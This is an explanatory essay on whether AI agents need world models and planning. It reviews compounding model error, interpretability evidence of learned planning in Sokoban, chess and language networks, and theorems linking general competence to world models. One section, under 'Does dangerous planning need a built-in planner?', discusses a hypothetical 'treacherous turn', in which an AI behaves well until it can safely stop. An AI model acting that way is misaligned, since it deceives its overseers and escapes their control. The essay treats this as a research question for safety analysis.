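When the state is something like a position, the model is usually a little wrong rather than simply right or wrong. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) identifies two sources of error in a long prediction. The model is imperfect, and after the first step it also starts from a slightly wrong state, because its input is its own previous prediction. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the error after H steps is at most

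ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the field, gives a similar formula, in which the limit on the accumulated error depends heavily on L. With an error of 1 millimetre per step, the limit after 50 steps is about 1 centimetre if L is 0.9, 5 centimetres if L is 1 and 1.16 metres if L is 1.1. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is like the case where L is 0.9, because marbles that start in slightly different places end up together. Billiard balls that keep colliding are like the case where L is 1.1, because small differences in where they start grow with each collision.

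This is a problem for planners, but the formula gives a worst case. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (Wissmann, Hein and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of estimating the value of actions from a fixed set of recorded data, one using long sequences of predictions from a learned model and the other model-free. The model-based estimates could be significantly more accurate, even though the model's error for a fixed list of actions grew exponentially. A likely reason is that a policy adjusts its actions to the current state instead of following a fixed list. If a robot drifts to the left, its policy steers it back to the right, both in reality and in the model's predictions.

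A planning agent can also replan after every action, starting each time from what it has just observed, so its model's errors build up only over the distance it looks ahead. It can shorten that distance where its model is unreliable, as the algorithm in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does. In the paper's tests, that algorithm did better than both the model-free methods and the other model-based methods it was compared with. If the agent has the exact rules, as in chess, there is no model error to build up.

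Model-free learners have a similar problem. Q-learning updates each value using its estimate of the next one, so errors in one estimate spread to others. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses this to argue for predicting further ahead. If the agent simulates H steps and relies on a value estimate for everything beyond them, that estimate counts only γ^H as much as an immediate reward, or 13% when γ is 0.99 and H is 200. The method stops a simulation early when the model becomes too uncertain. An agent that looks further ahead relies more on the model and less on the value estimate, and whether this helps depends on which is less accurate.

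### Choosing the model's mistakes

Planners also tend to choose futures that their model overrates, as in the earlier example of the two forks, and searching more widely can make this worse.

Suppose an agent considers several plans that are all worth 0, and its model estimates each plan's value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The plan that looks best will appear to be worth 1.5 on average if the agent considers 10 plans, 2.5 if it considers 100, and 3.2 if it considers 1,000. Here, more search only increases the error in the estimate for the chosen plan. When plans do differ in value, more search can still find better ones, but those plans will tend to be worth less than the model predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation. One defence is to train several models and give less weight to plans on which they disagree.

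Q-learning also overrates some actions, because its update uses the largest of several estimates, and the largest is often too high. But an agent that learns while it acts soon tries the action it has overrated, and the lower-than-expected reward brings the estimate down. A planner gets the same correction only if it keeps updating its model from experience, and in the meantime its search may find a different error in the model.

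### Paying for computation once

Planning also takes a lot of computation. AlphaZero's search runs its network hundreds of times for a move, while playing the network's first choice takes one run. Amos (2023) says in *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* that predicting solutions with a trained model can be many orders of magnitude faster than working out each one afresh. If training a network takes as much computation as a billion runs, and each decision then takes one run instead of 800, the savings make up for the training after about 1.25 million decisions, which a company with millions of users reaches quickly.

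The AI researcher Beren Millidge bases a more general argument on this in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). Millidge considers an agent made of a world model, a planner and a reward function, each of which could be replaced without changing the others. Such an agent can take on a new goal immediately, but it has to plan every decision and learn things about the world that don't matter for its present goal in case they matter for a future one. A model-free policy avoids both by learning only what helps it earn its reward and exploiting patterns that recur in its task.

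Millidge accepts that this makes the policy inflexible. A policy that works well for one reward may be very bad for another, and it loses information that was useless for the old reward. He thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile for an agent with one task or a few similar ones. That is a problem for anyone defending a model-free AGI, which would have to handle many kinds of task. One reader of his essay suggested that large language models partly avoid the problem, since they can pursue almost any goal that people plausibly have. An agent that learns many goals in advance is less likely to face an entirely new one, but it gives up some of the efficiency of specialising.

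In an earlier essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Millidge wrote that planning tends to work best in narrow, well-understood settings such as board games. It has more trouble when there are very many possible actions, when chance matters a lot, or when the agent can't see everything and so has to consider what might already be true as well as what might happen next. But Millidge also wrote that a chess program can reach any level of play with only the rules and enough computing power, whereas a purely amortised player would have to see millions of games, and he doubts that neural networks can generalise arbitrarily far beyond their training.

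### Who defends a purely model-free AGI?

None of these authors argues that a finished AGI would have no world model and never plan. Brooks came closest, but he was mainly describing insect-like robots, and he allowed for maps and plans by the time Toto was working. Silver, Singh and colleagues defend a way of training agents and leave open how the agents work inside. The same is true of researchers who cite [strong model-free game players] as evidence that agents can learn a lot without a model, or who cite AIQI, an idealised universal agent that learns without a model.

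Millidge, probably the best representative of this side, expects AGI to be a "primarily amortized hybrid", though he says he is highly uncertain about this. Learned reactions would produce most of its behavior, and planning would produce the rest. He thinks people work this way too, reacting automatically when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and planning when the task is new and they have the energy.

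Someone who takes this view can agree with Brooks about most behaviour and with the LessWrong commenter about AGI. Kirsh summed up Brooks's challenge as the claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Even if that is right, and the same share needs no planning, the other 3% could include most of mathematics, programming and long-term strategy.

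## The view that model-free training can itself produce planners

The third position in the debate is that model-free training can produce an agent that models the world and plans. If planning helps an agent earn reward, and its network is capable of the necessary computation, then a method like policy gradients may strengthen that computation along with everything else that raises the return. Evolution has no model of the world either. It spreads the genes of animals that leave more offspring, without first predicting what those genes will do, yet it produced people, who predict and plan.

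The commenter who made the frog comparison accepts that model-free training can produce planners. They describe evolution as a model-free learner that produced animals which learn by trial and error, and say some of those animals also learn models and plan with them. Byrnes also cites evolution and accepts the possibility in principle, but he expects the planners worth worrying about to have a planning component that people wrote.

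So the remaining disagreement is about how much planning model-free training produces in practice. Several research groups have looked for planning inside trained networks.

### What would count as planning inside a network

Suppose a network steers an agent through a maze, and researchers can tell from the network's internal activity that the agent will turn left at a fork ten moves from now. At least three things could explain this.

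The activity may only store information. Perhaps it records where the exit is, and an observer who knows the agent's habits can predict its turn from that. If the network doesn't use this information to choose the route, changing it won't change what the agent does.

The network may instead have learned a heuristic, such as turning left in mazes of this shape. In that case, changing the activity could make the agent turn right even though the network never compared the two routes.

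Or the network may search, which would mean representing both routes, computing something about where each leads, and selecting one. Making the end of the left-hand route look worse should then shift the choice to the right, and disabling whatever compares the routes should leave both represented and neither selected. This is the hardest of the three possibilities to demonstrate, and most experiments have not done so.

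### Extra time in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. The network had no component for predicting the next state and no search procedure. Its memory was laid out as a grid, like the board, and carried over from one move to the next. The network ran its three layers three times before each move. They trained it with a policy gradient, using a learned value function as the baseline. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of new levels.

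Guez and colleagues proposed to judge planning by behaviour. They reasoned that a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data and perform better when given more computing time. Their network met all three criteria. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller version. The larger network also lost only 3.5% of its performance when levels had seven boxes instead of four.

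To test the effect of thinking time, researchers held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels without further training.

A planner would behave like this, but so might a network with good heuristics. The network's memory is blank when a level starts, and information may need several rounds to travel across the board, so a heuristic that depends on the whole board could also improve with a few extra steps.

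### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

Bush and colleagues used probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For every square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square, and it had 160 adjustable parameters, so it could hardly have solved the level itself. The probes did far better than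 similar ones that were given the board instead of the network's memory. When the team drew the answers as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

These routes changed as the network ran. In one level, the arrows first marked a short but blocked route for a box, then switched to a longer, open one. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 rounds of computation, the routes became steadily more accurate. The routes also became readable at about the stage of training when the network began to benefit from extra time.

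To check whether the network used the routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, then altered the network's memory so that it marked the squares on the short path as "never" and the first square of the long path as part of the plan. With these edits in the network's third layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level 98.8% of the time. With edits of the same size in random directions, it did so 27.8% of the time. In 200 similar levels, the edits made the agent push a box the long way round 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

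This rules out the possibility that the network merely stores information. It is weaker evidence of search, because the claim that the network evaluates its routes is based on examples in which it replaced a bad route with a better one. A heuristic that gradually corrects its first guess could produce the same examples.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder version of the editing test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probe predicted a box's movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. But when they edited the direction a box would move, the agent followed the edit only 49% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously ruining the level. Edits to the agent's own path worked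 7% of the time, or 21% on the more generous count.

The method may have caused some of these failures. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the plan for one square at a time, so the rest of the network's memory was still inconsistent with the edit. When they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

They also explained why the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles came in the first five steps of a level, and about three quarters of those early circles disappeared when the network got six steps of computation before its first move. When the researchers trained new versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, those versions often stood still instead. The circles mostly gave the network more time to compute, and model-free training had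 produced them because hasty pushes lose levels.

Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They couldn't find any internal estimate of how good each plan was. The levels that needed more thinking time also didn't tend to be the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions.

### How the network finds a route

A year later, some of the same researchers worked out much of the mechanism, and it looks more like search than they had expected. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network's channels, each of which stores one number for every square of the board. They found that many channels stand for a direction of movement. A high number for a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right when it reaches that square.

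The network builds a route in the following way:

- It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
- Its weights then copy activity from each marked square to the next square in the same direction, so that the route gets longer. Other, weaker weights let the route turn a corner.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. This spreads back along a blocked route and erases it, which lets a different route grow.
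- Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The copying weights encode where a push in each direction will move a box. This information is part of a world model, though nobody trained the network to have one.

The last step provides the test for search. Taufeeque and colleagues made a level in which a box could reach its target by going down then right or by going right then down. Both routes appeared in the network's memory at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. So the network holds alternatives and selects between them.

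The network usually selects short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The activity along a route doesn't reflect its length, even though the agent lost reward for every step in training. The researchers could use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Toto, the robot in Brooks's laboratory, also found its way with a signal that spread from place to place, but Matarić designed Toto's method, while the Sokoban network learned its method through training on reward.

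The mechanism also suggests why the network fails on long routes. In the 2024 tests, the researchers adapted the network to boards larger than those it had trained on, and gave it simple but long zigzag corridors. It solved them up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much time it had to compute. It probably failed because activity fades as it spreads. When the later study made the copying weights 1.4 times as strong, the network could hold longer routes and solved a level of 40 by 40 squares.

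This is the best evidence for the third position. The training was model-free, yet the resulting network contains part of a world model, builds plans, revises them and chooses between alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained separately. But Sokoban suits this kind of planning very well. Each push affects only neighbouring squares, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board, so the network can find a route by spreading activity across a grid. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a network of a different design, but they leave open whether a generic agent could learn to plan in a generic environment.

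### Learning to learn, and the two-step task

The rules of Sokoban never change, but another line of research, called meta-reinforcement learning or learning to learn, trains networks on a family of related tasks so that they get better at picking up each new one. A slow model-free algorithm adjusts the weights over many tasks. The weights then stay fixed, but the network has a memory, and what it stores there during a new task can change how it acts. The network has then learned a learning method, which need not resemble the algorithm that trained it. The commenter's account of evolution has the same structure.

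In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues tested whether the learned method could be model-based. One of their tests was the two-step task, which psychologists use to tell planning from habit in people and animals.

In a typical version, the player presses a left or right button and then arrives in room A or room B. The left button leads to A 80% of the time and to B 20% of the time, and the right button does the opposite. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and now and then the rooms swap. If B is currently the good room, the right button earns a reward with probability

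0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and the left button with probability 0.26.

The informative trials are the ones with an unlikely result. Suppose the player presses left, arrives in B, which is the less likely room after pressing left, and gets a reward. The simplest model-free learner becomes more likely to press left again because it was rewarded after doing so. A planner infers that B is probably the good room and that the right button is more likely to lead there, so it switches to the right button.

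Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train a network with a memory on this task, then froze its weights. The frozen network switched after trials like this one, as a planner would, so model-free training had produced model-based behaviour.

But the two-step task doesn't separate planning from habit as cleanly as this suggests. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) that some model-free strategies can pass for planning on it. For example, an agent could follow a fixed rule:

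| Last trial | Next press |
|---|---|
| Reward in A | Left |
| No reward in A | Right |
| Reward in B | Right |
| No reward in B | Left |

This agent also switches after an unexpected reward in B, but it never predicts where a button will lead. As long as the left button is always more likely to lead to room A, training can build that fact into the rule.

A better test would be to swap the buttons, so that left now usually leads to B, and let the agent see a few trials without rewards. An agent using the fixed rule would keep applying it unchanged. An agent that plans with an up-to-date model would change its choices as soon as rewards returned. A network might fail this test simply because the buttons never swapped in training. If they did swap in training, the network would have to track where each button leads, and so would have a world model that it revises during the task.

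### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program of the same kind as AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied whether its network looks ahead internally when run without the tree search.

Jenner and colleagues took 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece on the first move, the opponent captures it on the second, and the player makes the winning move on the third. The network processes each square separately, so they could look for signs of the third move on the square where the piece would land.

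For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position with a different best move. They ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its activity on one square with the activity from the altered position. When they did this in a middle layer, on the square where the third move would land, the probability of the first move would typically drop from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activity on most other squares had far less effect. They also found a single connection that carries information from the square where the third move lands back to the square where the first move lands. Removing it cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles, a bigger effect than removing the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network. A simple probe could identify where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the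 network.

So the network uses information about a future move to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they examined only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) and found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also reports evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, though how it looks ahead varies widely with the position. To show that the network chooses a move by comparing these sequences, researchers would have to alter its internal representation so that one sequence appeared to end worse, then check whether it chose a move from another sequence instead.

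Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. They worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have played the winning move if stopped at an earlier layer, but its final output was a different move. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were present in these puzzles too. Some of the solutions were checkmates in two. Many involved sacrifices, which the network usually replaced with quiet moves.

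Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour cautious play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. When they adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of puzzles, the same kind of adjustment raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network then failed some puzzles it had previously solved. An ordinary tree search on the 8,648 puzzles nearly always found the right move. In this network, then, learned habits sometimes override look-ahead, whereas a tree search that has found a forced checkmate will play it.

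The chess results support the third position less directly than the Sokoban ones because Leela's training was not model-free. According to Jenner and colleagues, this version of the network learned from games that an earlier version had played using tree search. It may have learned to look ahead because that helped it imitate the good moves found by search. This makes it an example of amortisation in which the network learned some of the search method as well as its results.

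### Choosing the rhyme first

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports something similar in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the first line of a rhyming couplet, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

Although the model writes one token at a time, activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before it wrote the first word of the second line, so it did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote one that ended in "green", although this spoiled the rhyme. The earlier words in the line also changed to lead up to the new final word.

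This is a plan in the sense that a goal several words ahead guides the next word, and the model had at least two candidates for that goal. It is less clear whether the model searched. It may have produced both rhymes by association and picked the more familiar one without working out what line would lead to either. One test would be to make "rabbit" a bad choice for a reason that only shows up midway through the line, for instance by banning a word that the line would need. A model that searches should drop "rabbit" before it starts writing, while one that relies on association would start the line and get stuck.

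The result doesn't hold for every language model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the same kind of task to Google's small model Gemma 2 2B and found that it improvised its rhymes. On programming problems, even similar ones, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that explanations like Anthropic's apply only to the prompt the researchers examined, whereas analyzing a network's weights, as they did with the Sokoban network, gives an explanation that applies to every input.

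Claude is also not a clean example of model-free training, because of its pretraining. Poets choose their rhymes in advance, so a network can better predict the next word of a poem if it can work out how the line will end. Claude may have learned to plan by predicting the writing of people who plan. Language models can also plan in their chains of thought, where anyone can read the alternatives, but Claude did not use a chain of thought here.

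### Does dangerous planning need a built-in planner?

Byrnes knows that some planning arises without anyone programming it. He guesses that such planning will stay minor, and that agents without a built-in planner will be incapable of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. He calls this a hunch he can't prove.

Byrnes thinks a learned planning algorithm would be much worse than one that people write. The person he was debating leaned toward the opposite view, citing Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that learn using large amounts of computation have tended to beat methods that rely on knowledge people built in. By that reasoning, a learned planning algorithm might turn out much better.

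In Sokoban, the learned planner outperformed two built-in ones on the standard test levels. Guez and colleagues' network solved 99% of them, compared with 84% for an agent that simulates futures with a learned model and 56% for a network whose structure imitates value iteration. On the hardest levels, explicit search did better but took much longer. A tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% in 10 hours, while a version of their network with nine separate layers solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

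The same experiments show that a network's design matters even when nobody builds in a planner. A network whose memory was not laid out as a grid solved only 74% of the standard levels, and a network of that general type did no better with extra thinking time. The other participant in the debate had suggested a compromise in which people give an agent a strong tendency to learn planning without forcing it to. The Sokoban network may be an example, though Guez and colleagues describe its built-in tendencies as weak.

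These comparisons don't settle the argument with Byrnes. The Sokoban network needed a billion steps of training to plan well in a game with simple rules, and its plans cover dozens of moves on a small, fully visible board. A treacherous turn would require plans about people, over months, in situations the agent had never trained on. Evolution eventually produced animals capable of that, but with far more trial and error than any laboratory could repeat.

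Byrnes does agree with his opponent that a company shouldn't assume its AI can't plan just because nobody wrote planning code.

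## Does success at many goals prove that an agent has a world model?

In the Sokoban and chess experiments, researchers looked inside particular networks. Others have tried to prove that any agent that acts well enough must have a world model, however it was built or trained.

The best-known early attempt to prove that success requires a model is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a house. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, explain that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator which makes the system as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule instead of choosing at random. The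 theorem counts this rule as a model because it pairs each state of the system with an action, but the rule may pair every state with the same action. For example, if a greenhouse stays steadiest with its vent open, a vent rusted open is a good regulator, even though nobody would say that it models the greenhouse.

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove the stronger result that if an agent can achieve many different goals in one environment, its choices contain enough information to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state.

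### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. It assumes that the agent always sees the current state, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes anything irreversible, such as breaking a glass or, because pawns can't move backwards, playing a single game of chess, unless starting a new game counts as a move.

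The agent receives a goal rather than a reward, and its policy picks each action based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these in a fixed order, and its depth, n, is the number of parts. For example, "Go to the kitchen, then go to the charging station" has a depth of 2.

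A goal can also let the agent choose between alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare the chance that the repair will fail with the chance that it won't find an engineer.

An agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 achieves it at least 54% of the time. The theorem covers any agent that stays within its failure rate on every goal up to depth n.

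### How a choice reveals a probability

Imagine a robot that can pull a lever, which opens a hatch with probability P. An observer wants to know P but can't watch the lever. The observer can only give the robot goals and see what it does first.

The observer offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can raise its left arm, then pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open at most k times. Or it can raise its right arm, then pull the lever ten times and have the hatch open more than k times. The robot has no control over how often the hatch opens, so its only real decision is which arm to raise. If P is 0.3, its chances are:

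| k | Left arm: at most k openings | Right arm: more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

The best possible robot raises its right arm when k is 2 or less and its left arm when k is 3 or more. The observer, who never sees the hatch, sees the robot switch arms at 3, divides 3 by the ten pulls and gets 0.3.

An imperfect robot can raise the wrong arm only when the two chances are close enough for it to stay within its failure rate. With a δ of 0.1, this robot must still switch at 3. With a δ of 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4, giving an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

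A goal with ten pulls has a depth of 21, because raising an arm counts as one part and each pull counts as two, the pull and its outcome. Deeper goals allow more pulls, and with more pulls, the share that open the hatch tends to be closer to P, so the switch gives a more precise estimate. The observer can build a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

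### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate, P̂, satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| P | δ | n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 401 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 901 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

Making the goals four times as deep halves the error. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. But if it maintains that rate at depth 901, its choices give as precise an estimate of P as those of a far more reliable agent at depth 101.

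In the last row, P is 0.01 and the possible error is larger than P, so the guarantee allows for an agent that hasn't learned that the event can happen at all. With 50 pulls, a hatch that opens one time in 100 will probably never open, so the best possible robot makes the same choices as it would if the hatch were welded shut. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the true value would require goals with a depth of about 22,000. An agent can therefore be very good at fairly long tasks and still be ignorant of rare events, including important ones such as fires and crashes.

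At the other extreme, the error is zero for outcomes that always happen or never happen. If an outcome is impossible, any agent with a δ below 1 must avoid the alternative that depends on it. So in an environment without randomness, even a very unreliable agent's policy contains the environment's exact rules, provided that the agent has some success at every goal.

These are the true probabilities, not just the agent's beliefs. An older theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage shows that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if it had beliefs and preferences, but those beliefs could be completely wrong. Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion because they assume that the agent succeeds. They also show that if the agent only chooses well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes.

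### Agents with only immediate goals

When n is 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent makes the best possible choice for every goal about the next state, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

For example, an agent has two buttons, and its goal is for a lamp to be on at the next step. It always presses the left button. This shows that the left button is at least as good as the right one, but perhaps both buttons always work, or neither ever does. An agent can know which action is best without knowing how likely that action is to succeed.

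The agent may still have learned more than its choices show. If it learned by Q-learning, with a reward of 1 whenever the lamp came on, its value for each button would approach the probability that the button turns on the lamp. So an agent with only immediate goals may have a world model, even though the result shows that it doesn't need one.

Agents with a single distant goal, like the fielder running to catch a ball, also fall outside the theorem.

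### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action could lead to at most five different states. The agents learned from a record of random actions, between 500 and 10,000 steps long, and the researchers trained ten agents for each length. The procedure then asked them to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

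| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and their choices gave more accurate estimates. Asking about goals deeper than 100 hardly improved the estimates. By then, most of the remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned, which more questions could not fix.

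Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its δ was 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that value. The procedure still worked fairly well because the agents did well on average. The average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict.

How impressive these errors are depends on which outcomes the averages include. Richens and colleagues say they averaged over all combinations of state, action and outcome. If that includes outcomes that never happen, guessing zero for every probability would give an average error of 0.05, because the probabilities of the 20 next states add up to 1. If it includes only the five or fewer outcomes that can happen, the same guess would give an average error of at least 0.2.

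The agents in this experiment were also model-based. Each one built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, although the procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent known to have one. It doesn't show that model-free agents have models. The probes of Sokoban networks are better evidence for that.

### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

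The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the current state. Real agents often act partly at random and see only part of the current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents.

Randomness makes the theorem weaker. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise reveals nothing about the lever, yet it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible robot because it picks the better arm half the time. The extended theorem therefore requires a δ below 0.5 and allows larger errors. With P at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and n at 101, the error limit rises from 0.07 to 0.12. The limit still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting at random.

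The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even for an agent that can't see anything. A blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually have pulled the lever ten times, without knowing it. Since the goal has no deadline, this works as well as any other strategy. The robot only has to raise the correct arm at the start, and to choose it, the robot needs to know roughly how often the hatch opens.

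Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slowness counted against the agent. It fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state. If every state looks the same to the agent, it can achieve any possible goal about its observations without knowing which states its actions lead to.

The blindfolded robot also shows how narrow the theorem's goals are. They test whether an agent knows the odds, but not whether it can find its way around efficiently. This makes the theorem more surprising, since it applies even to agents with little skill, but it also means we learn little from the proof about the competence people usually want from an agent.

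Cifuentes also greatly reduces the number of goals an agent has to be good at. The original goal for 50 pulls, written out in full, lists every possible order of openings and failures, about 10¹⁵ in all. Cifuentes uses goals that list only two sequences, one all openings and the other all failures. If P is 0.3, the robot should prefer three failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.7³, or about 0.34, to a single opening. It should prefer a single opening to four failures in a row, which have a probability of about 0.24. Those two choices show that P lies between 0.276 and 0.318. As the goals get deeper, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original formula guarantees.

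### Changes to the environment

All these agents pursue new goals in a familiar environment. An earlier theorem, published by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in 2024, concerns agents that must cope with changes to the environment itself. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to enough different changes must have learned a causal model, which records what causes what.

An agent needs strictly more knowledge to handle outside changes to its environment than to choose well without them. The state of a greenhouse, for example, might include both its temperature and the reading on its thermometer. To choose well, an agent only needs to know how likely each combination of temperature and reading is after each action. These probabilities don't show whether the heat moves the thermometer or the thermometer heats the greenhouse. If someone warms the thermometer by hand,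 the agent has to know that the heat moves the thermometer, and not the reverse, to realise that the plants are no warmer.

### AIXI and AIQI

A more recent theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. It comes from research that began with AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI assigns a weight to each environment in a huge collection of possible ones. As it acts, it gives more weight to the environments that predicted its observations and rewards well. It chooses the action with the highest expected return across the whole collection, assuming that its later choices will also be the best possible. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it to study what an extremely capable agent would do.

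AIXI clearly has a world model. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), every other agent that researchers had proved optimal in such general settings also had one. The paper describes the first that doesn't, called AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction).

AIQI predicts its own returns using a large collection of predictors. Each predictor takes the history so far and a possible next action, and gives probabilities for the return over the next H steps. AIQI gives more weight to the predictors that have been right about past returns. It usually chooses the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally takes a random action instead. It doesn't simulate the environment or compare sequences of actions.

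AIQI gets returns late. If H is 10, then at step 100 it can't yet calculate the return that followed its action at step 95, because five of the rewards are still to come. But it can use the returns that followed steps 90, 80, 70 and so on. AIQI therefore learns from returns at regular intervals, with a separate set of predictors for each starting point, so that one set is always ready.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any small number ε, AIQI can be set up so that its expected return eventually stays within ε of the highest expected return available to it. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, AIQI can get within 0.1 by predicting returns over 917 steps, rounding them to one of 10,000 levels, and acting at random about once in every 10,000 steps. The guarantee fails for AIXI at any ε below 0.25, because AIXI never acts at random.

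The proof relies on some very strong assumptions:

- AIQI pursues a single reward signal, which stays the same throughout.
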